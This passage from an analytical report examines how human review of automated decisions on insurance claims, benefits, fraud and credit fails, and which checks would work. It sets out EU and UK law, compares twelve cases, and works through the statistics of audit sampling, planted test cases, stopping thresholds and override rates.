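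The GDPR also treats fraud differently from ordinary lending. Its preamble mentions preventing fraud and tax evasion as purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions, with suitable safeguards. Fraud decisions are also harder to explain, because a detailed account of the model would help criminals evade it, and banks are often forbidden to tell customers about a money-laundering report. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in another credit case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that a person is entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. That approach could suit fraud scores, since a judge can examine a model without publishing it.

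### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The act does not define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

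The new law also relaxes the old rules by generally allowing companies and agencies to make significant decisions automatically if they tell the person and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which many insurance claims contain.

HMRC's suspension of child benefit would be a hard case under this test, because staff decided each suspension but followed guidance that no longer included checking employment records first. If "meaningful" means only that a person could have departed from the guidance, their involvement may be enough. If it means that the person must consider the relevant evidence, it probably isn't. European data protection authorities took the second view in their guidelines on the original GDPR. They wrote that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision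 and should consider all the relevant data.

The British test concerns what the employee does, while the SCHUFA ruling concerns how much the outcome depends on the score. They should usually lead to the same answer, but they could differ if a conscientious analyst spent twenty minutes on each account with no information beyond the score and its inputs. Her involvement might seem meaningful, but the score would still largely determine her decision.

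### The AI Act's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act adds a duty to design systems so that people can oversee them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) places this duty, set out in Article 14, among the technical requirements a developer must meet before selling a "high-risk" system. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 14 also explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

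Neither article requires a person to decide every case or mentions the time per case, although "support" could include it. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, since the Joint Research Centre's warning had little effect. Still, the articles describe what a reviewer needs better than the word "solely" does. A doctor whose screen showed only two codes and a button could formally reverse a denial, but she would have little basis for knowing when to.

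Punzi and colleagues point out that a developer building its product on another company's language model may not receive the technical information it needs, and the organisation using the product may then struggle to oversee it. An insurer can hardly train its staff to look for a summary tool's typical omissions if the supplier does not know them.

The duty applies only to high-risk systems, most of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes some claims and fraud systems but not others.

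| Use of AI | Does Annex III cover it? |
|---|---|
| A public authority decides who is eligible for essential benefits, or reduces or reclaims them | Yes |
| A lender assesses a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| A bank detects financial fraud | No, the credit-scoring entry excludes it |
| An insurer assesses risk and sets prices for life or health insurance | Yes |
| A private insurer decides health insurance claims | Not by name |
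| An insurer decides car or home insurance claims | No |
| A public authority examines asylum applications | Yes |

The entry on insurance covers "risk assessment and pricing", which normally happen before a customer buys a policy. A health insurer that uses AI to calculate a premium therefore has to meet the oversight duty, but an insurer that uses it to refuse to pay for an operation may not have to. An insurer that decides claims for a public health system could fall under the entry on public benefits.

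The act's definition of AI narrows its scope further, because the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules people have written. A European version of PxDx, which compares two codes with a list, might fall outside the act even if Annex III covered medical claims. So might a simple match between benefit and travel records. Article 6(3) also exempts some tools used for purposes listed in Annex III if they only prepare material for a human assessment and pose no significant risk. A supplier might claim this exemption for a program that summarises files. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and a summary that leaves out a decisive fact can affect the outcome.

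No insurer or agency has to meet the high-risk duties yet. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, and it has no general exemption for fraud detection or insurance claims. A customer in the EU whose bank closes her account because of a fraud score may be able to rely on the SCHUFA ruling now, even though Annex III will still not cover the bank's software in 2027.

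## What the cases share, where they differ and which checks work

Most laws on human review specify who must take part in a decision. Whether that person can catch a mistake depends on what she sees, how much time she has and what she can change. The table compares twelve cases on these points. Its fifth column gives the default, meaning what happened if nobody stepped in.

| Case | What the reviewer saw | Time per case | Power to change the outcome | Default | How errors came to light |
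|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's PxDx | Two codes and the coverage policy, by Cigna's account | 1.2 seconds on average, which Cigna disputes | Could refuse to approve the denial, by Cigna's account | The denial stood | Appeals and journalists |
| naviHealth's medical directors | The patient's clinical information | Unknown | Could approve or deny | The denial stood | Appeals |
| WISeR's clinicians | Visit notes, test results and earlier treatments | Unknown | Could approve or refuse | The patient waited | Complaints about delays; audit results unpublished |
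| Nevada's appeal referees | The draft, the transcript and their memory of the hearing | 10 to 30 minutes planned | Could revise the draft | The claimant waited | Tests on old appeals |
| Home Office pilot | The summary and the transcript | About 49 minutes | Could decide either way | The applicant waited | Specialists checked every summary |
| MiDAS working alone | No reviewer | None | None | A finding of fraud | Appeals, state auditors and the agency's later review |
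| HMRC's child benefit exercise | Travel records and guidance | Unknown | Unclear | Payments stopped | Parents' replies and a late payroll check |
| Block's alert analysts | Unknown | Unknown, after an average wait of 70 days | Could recommend a report | Payments continued | A state regulator |
| Bank of America's alerts below 20 points | Usually no reviewer | None | None | No investigation | The bank's own tests |
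| Air Canada's refund | A screenshot of the chatbot's answer | Unknown | Unknown | No refund | The customer |
| Klarna's assistant | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The chat ended | Unknown |
| Allegheny's call screeners | The call, the county's records and the score | 25 to 35 minutes | Could override, sometimes with a supervisor's approval | Unknown | Unknown; researchers later measured the effects |

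The time a reviewer spent on a case is unknown in half of the rows, even where the length of the customer's wait is public. In most rows where it is known who discovered the errors, patients, parents, customers, journalists or regulators found them. Nevada, the Home Office and Bank of America ran their own tests, but Bank of America was slow to act on the results.

### Four ways a review can fail

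A wrong decision can get past human review because the reviewer lacks the evidence, time or authority to correct it, or because the case never reaches the reviewer. One way to identify the cause is to ask whether a competent colleague with the same information and plenty of time would have caught the mistake. If not, the evidence was missing. If so, the reviewer probably needed more time. If the reviewer did notice the mistake but couldn't correct it, the reviewer lacked authority.

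| What was missing | Where it happened | Checks that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | PxDx, HMRC | Direct access to the file; audits that gather new evidence |
| Time | Block; PxDx, if the 1.2 seconds is right | Protected time; known test cases in the queue |
| Authority | Air Canada, perhaps naviHealth's coordinators | Second review by someone who can reverse the decision |
| A person | MiDAS working alone, Bank of America | Random samples of closed cases; a threshold that stops the system |

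Some of these assignments are uncertain. Air Canada's representative may have had the power to pay. The staff target that may have constrained naviHealth's coordinators is alleged, and the company says the coordinators use their own clinical judgement. Customers who give up on a chatbot belong in the last row, but no company in the table has published how many give up.

The cases also differ in how much of the harm a later correction can repair. HMRC could pay a family the months it had missed, which helps but doesn't undo a month of unpaid rent. A patient who leaves a nursing facility too early may never build up the strength she would have gained there. A refused asylum applicant may be in danger before anyone reopens the file. The less a later correction can repair, the stronger the case for a full file review before the decision.

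The cases also differ in who notices mistakes. People complain when their money stops, but not when a bank closes an alert about them or an insurer pays a bill it could have refused. An organisation whose mistakes mostly favour the person concerned therefore has to look for those mistakes itself.

### Auditing both paid and denied claims

American unemployment agencies audit random samples of both paid and denied claims, a check that most of the organisations in the table seem to have lacked. Each state draws the samples weekly, and independent state investigators audit them, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program Information Collection Renewal* (2026). The department's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B* sets the minimum at 360 or 480 paid claims per state each year, depending on the state's workload. States must also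 audit at least 150 denials in each of three categories: past earnings, the reason for leaving the last job, and continuing conditions such as looking for work.

Besides rereading the file, the investigators contact the claimant, past employers and anyone else with relevant information, so they can find facts that the first official never had. They can't always reach the claimant. In the 2023 audits of denials based on earnings, they completed 57% of cases without interviewing the claimant and relied on employers and records.

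*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for workers, draws on the federal audit results. Over ten years, between 9% and 19% of denials were improper. In 2023 the figure for denials based on earnings was 11.3%. Auditors completed reviews of 7,469 of the roughly 1.43 million denials in that category. Applied to the whole category, the rate implies roughly 161,000 improper denials, an estimate that counting appeals could not have produced. The states had already corrected some of these denials.

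The audits also help identify the causes of errors. In Georgia, incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in denials based on earnings. In California, 97% of such denials contained an error, but only 26% were improper. In most of the other denials with errors, the state had mishandled a required check of the claimant's more recent earnings, but the claimant would have failed that check anyway. Counting every procedural error as a wrong decision would therefore greatly exaggerate the harm.

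Appeals are a much weaker signal of error. The Inspector General's 2022 study of Medicare Advantage estimated that 13% of denials were wrong, but insurers had reversed only about 3% of the denials, according to Advisory Board (2022), a health care consultancy. Even if every reversal corrected a real error, more than three-quarters of the errors stood. The study also kept its costs down by reviewing cases in two stages. Coding experts read every case file, while physicians examined the medical records for only some of them, according to HHS OIG.

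Sampling can also miss errors. States must take part in the unemployment audits, so Michigan was presumably sampling cases while MiDAS issued thousands of false accusations. But a sample of 150 cases, spread over many reasons for denial, may have included few or no MiDAS findings. An agency that introduces new software should sample its decisions separately.

### How many cases to audit

Suppose 1% of an insurer's automatically closed claims are wrong. The chance that a randomly chosen claim is right is 0.99, so the chance that n of them are all right is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the insurer needs

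0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

and must therefore audit 299 claims. If auditors notice only half the errors, 1% behaves like 0.5%, and the number doubles to 598.

| True error rate | Cases needed if auditors notice every error | Cases needed if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

An audit of 299 cases is enough for an insurer with 100,000 closed claims or 10 million, because the required sample size hardly depends on the total. If the auditors find no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, or below 2% if auditors notice only half of the errors.

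Finding one error is much easier than measuring an error rate or comparing departments. According to CMS, Medicare's auditors once checked about 6,000 claims a year, which was enough for a national rate but not for reliable rates for each contractor or type of service. The agency now samples about 37,500 a year. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* puts the improper payment rate for 2025 at 6.55%, or $28.83 billion. That figure includes claims for which the provider sent no records, so it doesn't show that Medicare should have refused to pay 6.55% of the money.

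A random sample can easily miss errors in a rare type of case. Suppose 1% of claims include a scanned letter, the software gets 20% of those wrong, and it makes no other errors. The overall error rate is 0.2%, and a sample of 299 claims has only a 45% chance of containing an error. If the auditors sample only the claims with scanned letters, they need just 14 claims for a 95% chance of finding an error.

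Improper denials were similarly concentrated in the unemployment data. In 7% of denials based on earnings, the state had recalculated the claimant's earnings before the audit without considering an alternative period. More than half of these denials were improper, and they accounted for about 36% of all improper denials based on earnings. O'Rourke suggests that states recalculate when the facts are unclear, so a recalculation may help identify cases that deserve an audit.

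Fraud monitoring requires much larger samples because missed cases are so rare. In the opening section's example, the bank's detector misses 100 frauds among 989,110 unflagged payments. Investigators would have to check about 29,600 of these payments at random to have a 95% chance of finding one fraud. Sampling just below the threshold takes fewer checks because missed cases are likely to be more common there, as Bank of America found in its tests. But this sample will miss any scheme that the model gives a very low score, so a bank also needs a small random sample.

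### A second reviewer who starts afresh

A second reviewer adds little if she sees the same summary and recommendation as the first. If she works from the records without knowing what anyone else concluded, the organisation can also estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

Suppose two auditors separately read the same 500 denials. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 errors are on both lists. The first auditor caught 20 of the 30 that the second found, so she seems to catch about two-thirds of all errors, and her 40 would imply a total of about 60. Together they found 50, so about ten remain unfound. The estimate is too low if both auditors tend to miss the same things, as they would if a decisive document never reached the file. It also fails if one has seen the other's list, because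 the overlap then no longer shows how many errors each would catch alone.

The unemployment auditors and the Inspector General's experts came close to this kind of review, but they knew they were looking at denials, so their results are stronger evidence for gathering the facts again than for hiding the recommendation. Mello and colleagues propose withholding AI summaries and recommended denials but report no trial of the idea, and the experiments on deciding first had mixed results. An insurer could run its own trial by showing the recommendation to a randomly chosen half of its second reviewers and comparing how many known errors each half caught.

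### Test cases in the queue

Airports have long tested screeners, the security officers who review X-ray images of bags, during normal work. Software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows her whether it was a test.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined nearly 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners took at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the inserted images also found more of the real items. Overall, screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the inserted images. Some inserted images look artificial,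 and screeners may come to recognise them.

The tests also make threats less rare. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes an experiment with simulated security cameras in which people missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours. A reviewer who hasn't seen a wrong recommendation for weeks may similarly stop expecting one.

Comparing individual reviewers takes a surprising number of tests. In the earlier years of the airport study, about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. That is enough for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 took 214 tests per screener, averaged over the whole study.

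Planted cases are most useful in fast queues. If 3% of cases are tests, a reviewer has to handle about 3,300 cases to see 100 tests. A fraud analyst who clears 30 alerts a day would reach that total in about five months, while a medical director who decides three cases a day would need more than four years. For reviewers with so few cases, an insurer could combine the results of the whole department or have a colleague recheck their decisions.

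The airport's tests are also limited because they measure missed threats but not false alarms. A claims department should also plant cases where the recommendation is right, or reviewers could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

### Access to the file and time to read it

HHS OIG found in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* that some requests insurers considered poorly documented had enough support in the existing medical records. That is good evidence for giving reviewers direct access to the file, but the file can also be wrong. O'Rourke notes that in Georgia the wage records behind paid claims were correct only half the time. An official who relied on such a record would often be wrong however carefully she read it, so she also needs to be able to call the employer.

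The best evidence on protected time also comes from airports. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, cites a study in which the detection rate of screeners under a heavy workload dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster. The EU limits X-ray inspection to 20 minutes at a stretch, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. These results support regular breaks, but they don't show how long a claims reviewer can work without one, because reading a medical file is a different task from scanning images.

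Protecting the time for each case also limits how many cases staff can finish. A bank with more alerts than its analysts can examine has to hire more people, raise the alert threshold or decide in advance what happens to the rest. If it shortens the time per alert instead, it is implicitly deciding that some alerts won't be examined properly.

### When to stop the system

Sampling and test cases are of little use if the organisation ignores the results. Airport screeners who score below a set level on tests often have to retrain and recertify before they can inspect bags again. A similar rule for software would suspend its denials or automatic closures until somebody finds the fault. Nevada came close to this when disappointing accuracy delayed its launch, but there is little direct evidence on thresholds that stop software already in use.

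HMRC's child benefit exercise shows how such a rule could have worked. The pilot suggested that about 39% of the families whose payments HMRC stopped would be entitled. Before suspending anyone in the full exercise, HMRC could have investigated 200 randomly chosen families and agreed to halt if more than half were entitled. The true share was about 61%, so the sample would have been expected to include around 122 entitled families. The chance of finding 100 or fewer, which would have let the exercise continue, was roughly one in a thousand. HMRC would have needed employment records as well as telephone calls for these investigations, because families who have emigrated are harder to reach.

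The threshold for stopping an automated system has to allow for chance. Suppose an insurer tolerates a 1% error rate and audits 299 decisions. If it stopped the system after a single error, it would stop a system with exactly that error rate in 95% of audits. If it stopped the system only after eight or more errors, it would stop the same system in about 1% of audits, and would still stop a system with a 5% error rate in about 98%.

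How high an error rate to tolerate is partly a political choice. NELP's *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023) would require states to keep improper denials below 10%. The national rate for denials based on earnings was above 10% in 2023. But the proposal sets a standard for state agencies and would not switch off a particular program.

### Why override rates mislead

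Companies can easily count overrides, the decisions in which a reviewer departs from the recommendation. A low override rate could come from a good model or an inattentive reviewer, so the count alone is not a reliable measure of oversight. The table gives invented figures for three departments, each with 1,000 recommendations.

| | Accurate model, careful reviewers | Poor model, inattentive reviewers | Perfect model, mistaken reviewers |
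|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions remaining | 0 | 80 | 20 |

In general, if e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d is the share of wrong ones that reviewers correct, and f is the share of correct ones that they override, then

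override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f.

The company knows only the left side of the equation, and many combinations of e, d and f would produce it. A random audit can estimate e, and test cases can estimate d and f. Without these estimates, a manager who sees the rate fall from 4% to 2% can't tell whether the system is making fewer errors or the reviewers are missing more of them.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching how the rate of disagreement changes. Reviewers may be deferring to an AI agent if they disagree with it less often as its tasks become more complex, or if they spend less time on each case but approve just as many. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when more is at stake. They propose these signals without testing them, and the signals seem most useful for deciding where to audit.

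A target for the override rate would be worse than no target. Reviewers who had to override 5% of recommendations could meet the target by rejecting correct ones, as the last column of the table shows.

### What more review would cost

The strongest objection to careful review is that it costs money and delays payments to people who are entitled to them. The Department of Labor allows 10.2 hours for each unemployment audit. At that pace, 299 audits would take about 3,050 hours, or the work of one and a half to two full-time employees for a year. AAPC, an organisation for medical coders, reports that CMS permanently reduced its yearly Medicare audit from 50,000 claims to 37,500, which makes the margins of error about 15% wider.

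How much review is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be. If a full file review costs $300, 13% of proposed denials are wrong, and the reviewer catches half of those, the insurer spends about $4,600 for each wrong denial it prevents. That is far too much for the nerve test Cigna considered in 2014, where a denial saved about $135. It is easy to justify for a nursing-facility stay that costs $14,650 and may determine whether a patient walks again.

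| Type of case | Cost of a wrong decision against the person | Cost of a wrong decision in their favour | Review that seems proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small medical bill | A few hundred dollars | The same sum | Pay without review, or audit a sample of denials |
| Nursing-facility stay | Lost therapy and possibly lasting disability | About $12,700 more than home visits | Full file review before every denial |
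| Child benefit | About £170 a month, usually repaid later | The same sum, partly recoverable | Check records and contact the family before stopping payment |
| Card payment | A failed purchase | The stolen money | Ask the customer to confirm |
| Money-laundering alert | A closed account | Further crime, with other victims | Investigate before closing the account, and sample closed alerts |
| Asylum claim | Return to persecution | Protection for someone who doesn't qualify | Full file review |

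Even for small bills, the objection doesn't justify denying claims without reading them and never checking the denials. If Cigna's 300,000 denials were worth $135 each, it withheld about $40 million in two months. Auditing 299 of them at $300 each would have cost about $90,000, or 0.2% of that sum.

Most of these checks don't delay payments. An auditor can examine a claim after the insurer has paid it, and test cases take up only a few per cent of reviewers' time. After an audit, Medicare can recover overpayments or pay providers what it still owes them. The audits burden the doctors who have to supply the records, but they don't delay the patient's treatment.

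Full file review before a denial delays only the cases that the software has not approved. Without it, a valid request in that group might be wrongly denied, which takes longer to put right. To limit the wait, the insurer could set a deadline and approve any request it hasn't finished reviewing by then, accepting the cost, as Ohio's WISeR contractor planned to do while its system was unfinished. The insurer would then have a financial reason to employ enough reviewers. A bank can't safely use the same rule for suspicious transfers, because criminals would benefit from a long queue.
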